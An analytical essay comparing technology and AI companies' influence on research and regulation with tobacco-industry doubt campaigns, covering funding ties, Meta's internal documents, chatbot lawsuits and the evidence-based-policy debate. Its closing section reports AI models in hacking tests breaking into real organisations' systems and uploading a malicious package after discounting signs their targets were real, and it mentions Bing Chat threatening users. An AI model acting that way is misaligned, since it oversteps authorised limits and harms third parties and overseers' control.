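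Abdalla and Abdalla also went through the published records of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could establish the funding of 149, of whom 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. When they also counted student fellowships and past jobs, including internships, the share rose to 125 out of 148, or 84%. Among professors who had written at least one paper on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 had received direct funding, and 32 of 33 had some financial connection.

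These percentages exclude professors whose funding was unknown, who made up 44% of the total in the case of direct grants. The true share with direct funding would be 29% if none of them had it and 73% if all of them did. The tables also show little sign that companies single out ethics researchers. Among professors working on any kind of AI whose funding was known, 48 of 83 (58%) had direct grants, the same share as among those who had written on ethics. The companies may simply fund all kinds of AI research.

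Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need grants will drift towards questions their funders like, whether or not anybody plans it. They do not accuse the companies of setting out to corrupt anyone, and they point out that historians know what the tobacco companies intended only because litigation exposed their files. Google has used similar reasoning against one of its own critics, questioning the work of a watchdog group, the Campaign for Accountability, because the group took money from Google's rival Oracle.

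Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined disclosure more closely in a later study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They collected 295 social media papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They then searched public records for any funding the 1,210 authors had received from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, any jobs they had held there, and any papers they had written with those companies' employees. They counted a tie only if it fell within the three to five years for which the journal required disclosure. About 49% of the papers had an author with such a tie, but a reader could have learned of one from only 20% of them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

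Editors had industry ties as well. An editor with a recent tie handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and none of the published papers disclosed this. The true figures are probably higher, because public records revealed only 14% of the years of company funding that Bak-Coleman and colleagues found when they checked editors' CVs.

A tie in this sense can be as slight as one joint paper with a Microsoft employee, and it does not make a finding wrong. Ties matter more if industry money changes what scientists study. Industry ties were more common than average in research on people who share misinformation, which tends to put the responsibility on users, and less common in research on how platforms spread information. That pattern fits a company's interest in directing attention away from its product, but it would also appear if companies chose scientists who already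 preferred to study users. Papers on mental health, the subject of the lawsuits against Meta, had about the average share of ties. The study did not test whether scientists with ties reached friendlier conclusions.

### What Meta's staff wrote

Internal notes can sometimes reveal a company's purpose, which funding records cannot. In October 2026 a court filing made public Meta documents that the company had tried to keep confidential as communications with its lawyers. They concern Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* blames smartphones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta staff had set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" him, while the company rebuffed its own employees' proposals to study its effects on teenagers.

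O'Connor (2026), a philosopher of science and one of Bak-Coleman's co-authors, describes more of the papers' contents in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*. Meta's researchers complained that its lawyers were blocking studies of young people's mental health, and asked whether the lawyers would approve a study that covered only social support and positive outcomes. Staff planned to work with the National Academies of Sciences on an assessment of social media and young people, hoping to get credit for proposing it and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions". If they could not influence the Academies enough, they would turn to another group and make sure it did not evaluate the product's features.

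This is more like the Ethyl Corporation's arrangement with the Bureau of Mines than an advertising campaign. A company that keeps the most dangerous question off the research agenda can let honest scientists answer all the others. Public uncertainty about its product then remains high without anyone having to publish anything false.

The plan against Haidt looks cruder, and it is unclear how far it went. *Meta's Jonathan Haidt 'smear campaign' is Big Tech overreach* (Auerbach, 2026) describes the notes as a brainstorming session among members of a research team, not the company's top executives. In the notes, Curtiss Cobb, then a vice president of research, appears to say of academics, "Can't co-opt them, so how do we enrage them?" Someone hoped to get the statistician Andrew Gelman to write an attack on Haidt. *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*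 (Heer, 2026) reports that Gelman says nobody at Meta ever contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who had criticised the book, says Meta never approached her to shape her public statements. The notes are strong evidence that some staff wanted to manufacture academic opposition, but they do not show that any existing opposition was manufactured.

In November 2025 court filings, plaintiffs suing Meta alleged that the company had buried evidence from its own research that Facebook harmed people's mental health. In the study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. A Meta spokesman said the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). In August 2026, jurors in Tennessee's trial against Meta saw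 messages in which a senior Meta researcher called the states' allegations "somewhat hard to refute" and compared the company's strategy to that of tobacco firms (MLex, 2026).

In a separate trial that month, brought by a group of states in federal court in Oakland, California, Meta's lawyer argued that the company had been sensitive to the risks to teenagers, had tried to address them and had not deceived the public, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that a week later Meta agreed to pay that amount and strengthen its protections for children, settling the claims of 47 states. A company can settle because it fears losing, because it fears further disclosures, or because it considers the damage a trial would do to its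 reputation worse than the payment. The settlement ended the Oakland trial before anyone could weigh Meta's explanations and rule on them, as Judge Kessler had done with the tobacco companies' explanations.

Many people with no reason to protect Meta dispute the comparison with tobacco. O'Connor reports complaints from academics, often ones with industry funding, that technology products do not do the kind of harm that cigarettes do. Abdalla and Abdalla partly concede the point, accepting that most people think large technology companies have done more good than harm, and that a death from smoking is far easier to point to than damage from a recommendation algorithm. They also admit to using the comparison partly because people dislike tobacco companies and would therefore look harder at technology funding. That may be a good way to get a complacent profession's attention, but people's dislike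 of tobacco companies is not evidence about technology companies.

Other critics of Haidt doubt the causal claim itself. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, danah boyd (2026) writes that teenagers' problems "cannot be explained by their tech use" and that some of them would lose a lifeline if adults took their phones away. She has studied teenagers online since graduate school and has worked with Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service. She spent much of her career at technology companies, though never at Meta, which she calls unethical to the core. She may be wrong about Haidt, but Meta's wish to see him discredited is no reason to think she is insincere.

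### Chatbots and self-harm

Chatbot companies raise similar doubts about causation, mostly in response to lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thinking and drawn him away from people who could have helped. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using the chatbot the way the company had designed it to work.

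The argument conflates whether chatbots make suicide more common among their users with whether ChatGPT contributed to this particular death. A history of suicidal thoughts is relevant to the second question, because someone at high risk might have died anyway. But it does not rule out ChatGPT as a cause, since a death can have more than one cause and a bad response may be most likely to harm a vulnerable teenager. OpenAI was also replying to a lawsuit, where any defendant may contest causation. The tobacco companies went further by reassuring the public against the advice of their own staff. To show that OpenAI did the same, the family would need evidence of what its employees believed.

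Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, relied on a different defence. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The company's main argument for dismissing the case was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, as it had protected songs and games that earlier plaintiffs blamed for suicides. That argument, if valid, would apply even to a chatbot that had plainly done harm, so it casts no doubt on the science. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go forward. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, before any jury had considered what caused the deaths.

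State governments have since sued AI companies too. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and on 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Florida's 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT has contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide, and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. By that month more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Courts had also refused to let chatbot makers use Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Without that protection, more of these cases may reach the question of whether chatbots caused the harm, which the complaints allege but do not prove. Stan compares the legal strategy with that of the 1990s, when nearly every state sued the cigarette companies and the settlements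 changed how they sold their product.

It is hard to establish whether chatbots make people suicidal or help them, for reasons that no company created. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. The number is alarming, but it does not show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal, because so large a group will include many people who were already in distress, nor does it show how many of them the chatbot helped. To find out, researchers would have to compare what happens over time to similar people who do and do not use chatbots, or to people who use versions of a chatbot that respond differently.

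Unlike the cigarette companies, which kept their worst figures private, OpenAI volunteered the estimate. But it also holds the conversations and usage records that outside researchers would need for a proper study. As long as nobody else can see those data, the science will stay unsettled without the company having to argue that it is. This is true whatever the company's reasons for withholding the data, and privacy is a good reason for withholding some of them.

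### Lost jobs and OpenAI's economists

The accusation about jobs is closer to the tobacco pattern, because it concerns research that a company may have chosen not to publish. In December 2025 *Wired* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to release economic research that reflected badly on AI, including work on job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left the company, wrote in a parting message that its economic research team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for OpenAI.

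Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that because OpenAI was an actor in the world and not only a research institution, it should build solutions to problems as well as publish research on them. A spokesman said that OpenAI's economists did rigorous work on both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause, and that the team's scope had grown since the company hired its first chief economist.

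Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but it is awkward when that company's research is used as evidence. If OpenAI held back bad news until it had a remedy to announce, its published research would give a rosier picture than its economists had seen, even if every published figure were correct. Apart from the two internal messages, though, the public evidence consists of what unnamed people told a reporter. OpenAI has also published unwelcome findings, including a 2023 paper by its researchers and a university colleague which estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80% of American workers. Some AI executives publicly predict heavy job losses, which is hard to reconcile with an industry-wide effort to deny them.

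Independent economists were already divided when the allegation appeared. Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used American payroll records to track workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In August 2025 they reported that employment in this group had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed workers. That autumn, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found that chatbots had made almost no difference to pay or hours.

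These findings could all be right. Young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so a sharp fall in their hiring would barely change national totals. Danish employers may also have behaved differently from American ones. The cause of the American decline is harder to establish, because interest rates rose and technology companies cut back after a hiring boom in the same years. OpenAI therefore had no need to invent uncertainty about jobs. But it knows which businesses use its models and for what tasks, and few other organisations have records that could reduce the uncertainty as much. If the allegation is true, the main damage is the loss of that evidence.

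### What businesses tell regulators

Some scholars fear that AI companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material that only they can produce, a tactic known as information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this tactic in the comments that companies and others submitted on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. They removed submissions shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns and some other material, which cut 13,698 comments to 2,664, including 709 from businesses. They then used a language model to extract the citations. Checked against comments the researchers had marked by hand, about four-fifths of the citations it extracted were correct.

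Businesses cited less than any other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, trade associations gave 1.7 times as many citations as businesses did, and government bodies, civil society groups and universities gave 2.2 to 2.4 times as many. Businesses relied mainly on websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, including charities, universities, companies and trade associations.

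Tran and colleagues did not examine what each citation was for and do not know what most of the cited websites contained. They could not measure whether the comments changed any rule, since many of the proposals have not yet led to one. The difference between businesses and trade associations also complicates the result. Associations usually speak for the same companies but cited laws and government documents far more often, so some businesses may leave the documented arguments to them. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, testimony to Congress and the press, none of which the study covers.

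The result is evidence against the idea that companies flood this channel with studies. It is much weaker evidence on whether they manufacture doubt, because a company can demand more proof without citing anything. Robert Kehoe's 1925 rule, for example, required other people to produce the evidence. Tran and colleagues see a conflict between companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" and how little evidence they supply. Citing Stephen Casper and colleagues, they suggest that the calls may be a way to delay regulation. That is possible, but a count of citations cannot confirm it. Tran's team would have to read the comments to see how many businesses asked for delay and whether those businesses had good grounds.

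### When critics claim too much

Critics of the industry sometimes make the opposite mistake and present a weak or disputed figure as established. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had planned near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the roughly 88,000 residents of the surrounding municipality. Andy Masley, a blogger who checks claims about AI's environmental effects, challenged the comparison that November. It rested on a confusion between litres and cubic metres, which made the residents' consumption look a thousand times too small. With the units corrected, the data centre's maximum use was roughly comparable to the residents' use.

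Hao acknowledged the error and published a correction. Her concern is still valid, because a data centre that can take as much water as a municipality is a serious matter in a dry region. Nothing suggests that she meant to mislead. But the mistake made a local dispute over water look like an obvious outrage, and a reader who repeated the figure would have unknowingly helped to deflate ambiguity.

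Abdalla and Abdalla also overstate a figure, though less dramatically, when they write that 58% of AI ethics faculty look to large technology companies for money. Their tables count 19 of 49 professors, with 16 unknown, so the true share at the four universities could be anything from 39% to 71%. According to the title of O'Connor's article, it is "official" that technology is the new tobacco, but in the article she calls it "tricky to prove" that social media is harming young people's mental health. The documents she describes are good evidence that Meta tried to influence research, but they leave mostly open whether Instagram made teenagers ill.

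Critics can also overstate their case by treating disagreement as a sign of corruption. After the Meta documents came out, *The Times* of London ran an article that tied Odgers's criticism of Haidt to the company's plans. Heer read the unsealed notes and found no direct reference to her. He writes that the article did not claim Meta had paid her, but it made her criticism look suspicious. He adds that Haidt's research may have weaknesses, which will now be harder to discuss. Because Meta's staff wrote that they wanted academics to turn against Haidt, his supporters can more easily dismiss the academics who had already criticized him.

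boyd had a similar experience long before these documents existed. As a graduate student she oversaw the research for a task force on internet safety, which found that the danger from sexual predators differed from what politicians expected. By her account Richard Blumenthal, then Connecticut's attorney general, told her to go and find different data. A television journalist then questioned her for weeks about the studies behind the report. In their last call the journalist apologised and explained that her assignment had been to prove that boyd was falsifying data for the technology industry. She had found nothing of the kind and had dropped the story.

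## The dispute over demanding more evidence before acting on catastrophe

A family that blames a chatbot for a death can sue and demand the company's files, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has not happened, so people argue about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In 2024 this argument figured in the defeat of a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against disasters such as mass casualties. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, and several colleagues wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing harm on that scale. Newsom vetoed the bill and said the state's approach had to rest on evidence and science.

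In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both statements as examples of a growing call for "evidence-based" AI policy. They think this call can become a way to delay regulation indefinitely, and compare it to the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. Defenders of a high standard of evidence answer that a government should not restrict people because of a danger nobody can estimate.

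### A forecast from 2018

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, described how doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, might become a political tool. He saw several reasons why companies might exploit it. Large corporations might build the technology and would want to keep regulators away. They would not have to invent arguments, because many respectable computer scientists already doubted that superintelligence was possible or dangerous. The doubts would also be hard to dispel, because nobody had built anything like it. The evidence against cigarettes grew as smokers kept dying, whatever the tobacco companies said, but doubts about superintelligence could last until somebody built it.

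At the time, Baum found only hints of such a campaign. The sceptics were not paying for advertisements, and they mostly argued civilly, often in academic journals. One of them, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, had published a quotation comparing Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who warned about superintelligence, to Donald Trump, and then apologised. A survey of 45 projects to build AI with general abilities had found only two that dismissed the risks. Baum suspected some academics of playing down grand predictions to protect their field, because funders had cut its budgets after earlier hype. He also noted that Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had expressed doubts about superintelligence.

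Baum thought companies would probably pay for a campaign only if regulation threatened their profits. He took no position on whether superintelligence was dangerous, and his argument did not depend on the answer, since a company can exploit a doubt even if the doubt is correct.

### How the evidence can mislead

Casper and colleagues argue that a government that waits for evidence will learn about some dangers and miss others, because of who produces the evidence and how. They do not object to evidence itself. One problem they see is that companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web search chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from the failures.

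Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can easily find a model's openly abusive remarks about a group and train it to stop making them, but subtler prejudices remain in the way it describes people. Many of the standard tests meant to measure how harmless a model is mostly measure its general ability. And a good safety record may be weak evidence about a kind of failure that has never happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, in 1986.

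The researchers' backgrounds and interests create other distortions. The researchers come from a handful of countries and may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. They usually gain from new technology, and a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that the papers overwhelmingly stressed how well systems performed, with little about ethics or users' rights. Abdalla and Abdalla found that many researchers also work for, or take money from, the companies that regulation would affect.

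Only some of this bears on catastrophe. Researchers who look for caste prejudice in a chatbot can find it today. The argument about unprecedented failures is more relevant, but *Challenger* is an awkward example, because people had warned of the danger before the launch and the run of successes made their warnings easier to ignore. With AI, people disagree about what would count as a warning. Even if all six distortions are real, we can infer from them only that the evidence may be too reassuring, not by how much.

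Casper and colleagues then present three quotations with the subject blanked out and ask readers to guess which is about AI. A cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The physicist Fred Singer, arguing against climate policy in 1990, called the scientific base "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The quotation about AI comes from the 2024 letter by Lofgren and her colleagues, who allowed that the risks might justify a precaution, "but current evidence suggests otherwise".

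The quotations sound alike, but blanking out the subject also removes the facts needed to judge whether each speaker had a point. By 1965 scientists agreed that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1990 most climate scientists expected greenhouse gases to warm the planet but could not yet clearly separate that warming from natural variation. In 2024 AI experts still gave very different estimates of the danger. The cancer doctor was therefore asking for evidence that already existed, while Lofgren may have been asking for evidence that nobody had. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against drawing conclusions from quotations out of context. Their exercise shows that readers cannot tell from the wording of a demand for evidence whether the person making it is sincere.

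They make a more specific charge against *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement by 17 researchers: it did not mention that five of them had ties to companies. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had each co-founded at least one technology company that AI rules might affect. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but it did not say which.

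The complaint is fair, because a legislator reading a plea for caution about regulation would want to know that one of the people making it helped run AI research at Meta. But the ties do not make the plea wrong, and the charge does not apply to the other 12 authors. A longer version, published by a slightly larger group in *Science* in July 2025, listed many of the affiliations, including Li's and Stoica's.

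### The case for a high standard

One argument for a high standard of evidence is that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), both computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that if a government restricts AI because experts put the chance of human extinction at 10%, it must be able to explain where the 10% came from. They know of three ways to justify such a number and find that none of them works.

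Forecasters can estimate a risk by counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different reference class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed many people. None of these provides much evidence about whether anybody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

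A forecaster can also rely on theory. No recorded asteroid impact has ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate how much rarer large ones are and roughly how large one would have to be to make farming collapse worldwide. No comparable theory links today's AI to extinction, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them.

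The remaining way to estimate the risk is by judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too low to tell from zero on a chart of the results. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the estimates of these two quarters differ by a factor of at least 100, and that few people changed their minds.

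Comparing forecasters' track records doesn't settle whom to trust about rare events, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-hundred chance. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts for the first to be reasonably sure of scoring better. The number is so large partly because the two are answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but that is still more than anyone can check.

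The same scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to guess high, because it infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and that people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Casper and colleagues argue that there is a bias in the other direction, because researchers' interests make the evidence too reassuring. Neither side measures the bias it describes, so readers cannot correct for either.

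Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that anyone who gives a single figure for the probability of extinction understates the uncertainty. But a wide range of estimates doesn't show that the risk is low. A reader commented under their essay that uncertainty applies to both sides, and asked how they could be confident that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Claiming that a policy would raise a risk takes less evidence than estimating the size of that risk, but it still takes some, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave that argument to a later essay.

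Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the burden of proof. In a footnote, they write that people who call for restrictions must justify their estimates, and they set aside the possibility that the estimates are too low. Robert Kehoe likewise put the burden on people who wanted to restrict leaded petrol. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reason, since they are defending people's freedom and not a product. But the practical result is similar, because development continues by default as long as nobody can estimate the odds. They do want governments to act, and they favour policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is close to the unanimity rule.

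Bommasani and colleagues, whose statement Narayanan also signed, ask for a "high evidentiary standard" only when policymakers want a "highly committal" policy. They reason that major legislation could do more harm than good if legislators do not understand the risks. A cheap rule that a legislature could easily reverse would presumably need less evidence.

Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. His *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) argues that governments should keep the existing rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. For example, if a chatbot tells a terrorist how to grow a deadly virus but gives him only what he could have found with a search engine, it has added little danger, however terrible the virus.

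The comparison is useful for weapons, fraud and hacking, where earlier technology provides a baseline. It is less useful for the fear that people might lose control of an AI system, because no earlier software could have escaped control in that way. The marginal risk is then the whole risk, and nobody knows how large it is. Casado's condition also depends on information that the developers hold, since outsiders can compare a new model with a search engine only if somebody lets them test it.

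"I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," Casado told a conference in December 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He thought investors should have a voice but should not drive the conversation, as he said he had done over SB 1047.

### Rules that restrict and rules that produce evidence

The two sides are closer than they sound. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always sufficient, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see ignorance as a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules help reduce it.

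The paper lists 15 measures of this kind. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, have independent experts do the same, and report serious incidents. Developers might also have to document their computing power, their security and their procedures for shutting a model down. By February 2025, according to the paper, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures. The United States, Britain and Canada had each fully adopted only one, a public institute to study AI.

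Without such rules, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns businesses about engineers reporting design flaws by email, because an opposing lawyer might later use the message in court. A company that followed this advice carefully would leave historians no document like the Brown & Williamson proposal.

Process rules can also create unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues call this danger practically negligible compared with the possible harm from AI, but that comparison assumes the harm is likely enough to matter, which sceptics dispute. Their better argument is that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work voluntarily. They also address the objection that disclosure could lead to stricter laws later. They reply that such laws would pass because the information had persuaded legislators, and that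 a democracy should not protect itself from information. This is a good answer for citizens, but it will not reassure companies that fear stricter laws.

Many of the people who ask for more evidence also want rules that produce it. The 2024 statement recommended more transparency about how companies design and develop AI, though Casper and colleagues found its four milestones too vague to use. The 2025 version proposed that governments require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. It also acknowledged that people had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction, citing tobacco and fossil fuels. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* presents the 2025 version as a plan to use policy to produce evidence faster, so that a lack of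 evidence does not paralyse governments.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li and two other scholars to lead a study of how to regulate the most advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts observed harms as evidence, along with predictions from models, simulations, historical cases and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave. On this view, a legislator cannot dismiss a danger merely because nobody has suffered from it yet, though she can still question how much a simulation proves.

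The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt useless measures, but one that waits may leave people unprotected. The experts found that AI was already causing harms including scams, biased decisions and sexual images made without consent. They found only partial evidence on hacking with AI, biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of control over AI systems. A single standard of proof for "AI risk" would therefore be too strict for some of these dangers or too lax for others.

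The remaining dispute is mostly about restrictions. Casper and colleagues would sometimes restrict AI without complete evidence, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reject limits on AI development. A requirement to run safety tests on a model and publish the results only produces evidence, but it becomes a restriction if a regulator can use the results to block the model's release. The 2025 version of the Bommasani statement suggests agreeing in advance on how to respond to particular results. People could do this even if they disagree about whether a dangerous result will ever appear.

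### Baum's forecast and the 2026 elections

Large sums of money later entered the debate, as Baum had thought they might. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections). It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, puts its network's funding at $125 million. The donors are OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz, and that firm's two founders.

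But an AI developer also supplied much of the money on the other side. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to an affiliated super PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the super PAC more than $2 million. Unlike the cigarette companies, which largely acted together after 1953, the AI industry is divided here.

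Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred anyone from spending its donation on elections. Public First Action has nevertheless passed about $24 million to three super PACs, by Koltai's figures. The group does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell whose money that was.

Koltai, who works for the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for or against candidates in the 2026 congressional elections. The AI-funded advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior". Super PACs on the Public First side also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Another advertisement for Gober came no closer to mentioning AI than a phrase about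 "promoting American technology investment", according to a CNN story that KION carried.

Build American AI, the nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal instead of state regulation of AI, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Its advertisements ask people to help the American industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reported that the two groups were promoting the technology's economic benefits while the industry tried to draw attention away from AI's possible dangers.

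So Baum was right that companies and their investors might pay for a campaign once regulation threatened them. But unlike the tobacco companies' Frank Statement, these advertisements do not dispute the danger. An advertisement about China or Trump does not change how likely a voter thinks catastrophe is. The consultants may have thought that telling people not to worry about superintelligence would only remind them of it.

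In 2018, Baum found few attacks on people who warn about AI. Some of the industry's allies have since made such attacks, which comes closer to what Baum feared. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, attributed Americans' low opinion of AI to "propaganda money".

The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which from January 2027 will require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. These rules mostly produce evidence, so anyone who sincerely wanted more evidence might be expected to welcome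 them. Leading the Future may have objected only to a state making the rules, which it could show by supporting the same duties in a federal law.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is hard to read as a vote against regulation. In November, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, their largest outlay on a competitive race, and the candidate lost. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, and that most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost, whichever side was paying. The spending may have had aims besides winning seats. Sledge describes the model as one that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024, when they spent heavily to punish candidates who opposed them. A legislator who saw $8.1 million go into defeating Bores might decide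 not to propose a similar bill, and election results would not show that effect.

### When models broke into real systems

In 2024 Casado described the debate about marginal risk as one of "research questions and hypotheticals", but part of it is no longer hypothetical. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had got into real companies' systems during tests.

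Anthropic judged in September that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and that the configuration mistake was only partly to blame. The mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they continued despite signs that the targets were real. The claim that there is *no* evidence of advanced AI doing dangerous things outside a laboratory is now false.

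Lofgren and her colleagues, however, were writing about mass casualties and weapons, and these incidents came nowhere near that. The models were also doing what their testers had asked, which was to break into computers, rather than pursuing a purpose of their own. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in its four cases, which do not include a separate incident that British government testers reported. Many accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that hides what it is doing or resists people who try to stop it. A model that recklessly carries out an assigned task is a different problem, though it could still do serious damage if the task or the target were more dangerous.

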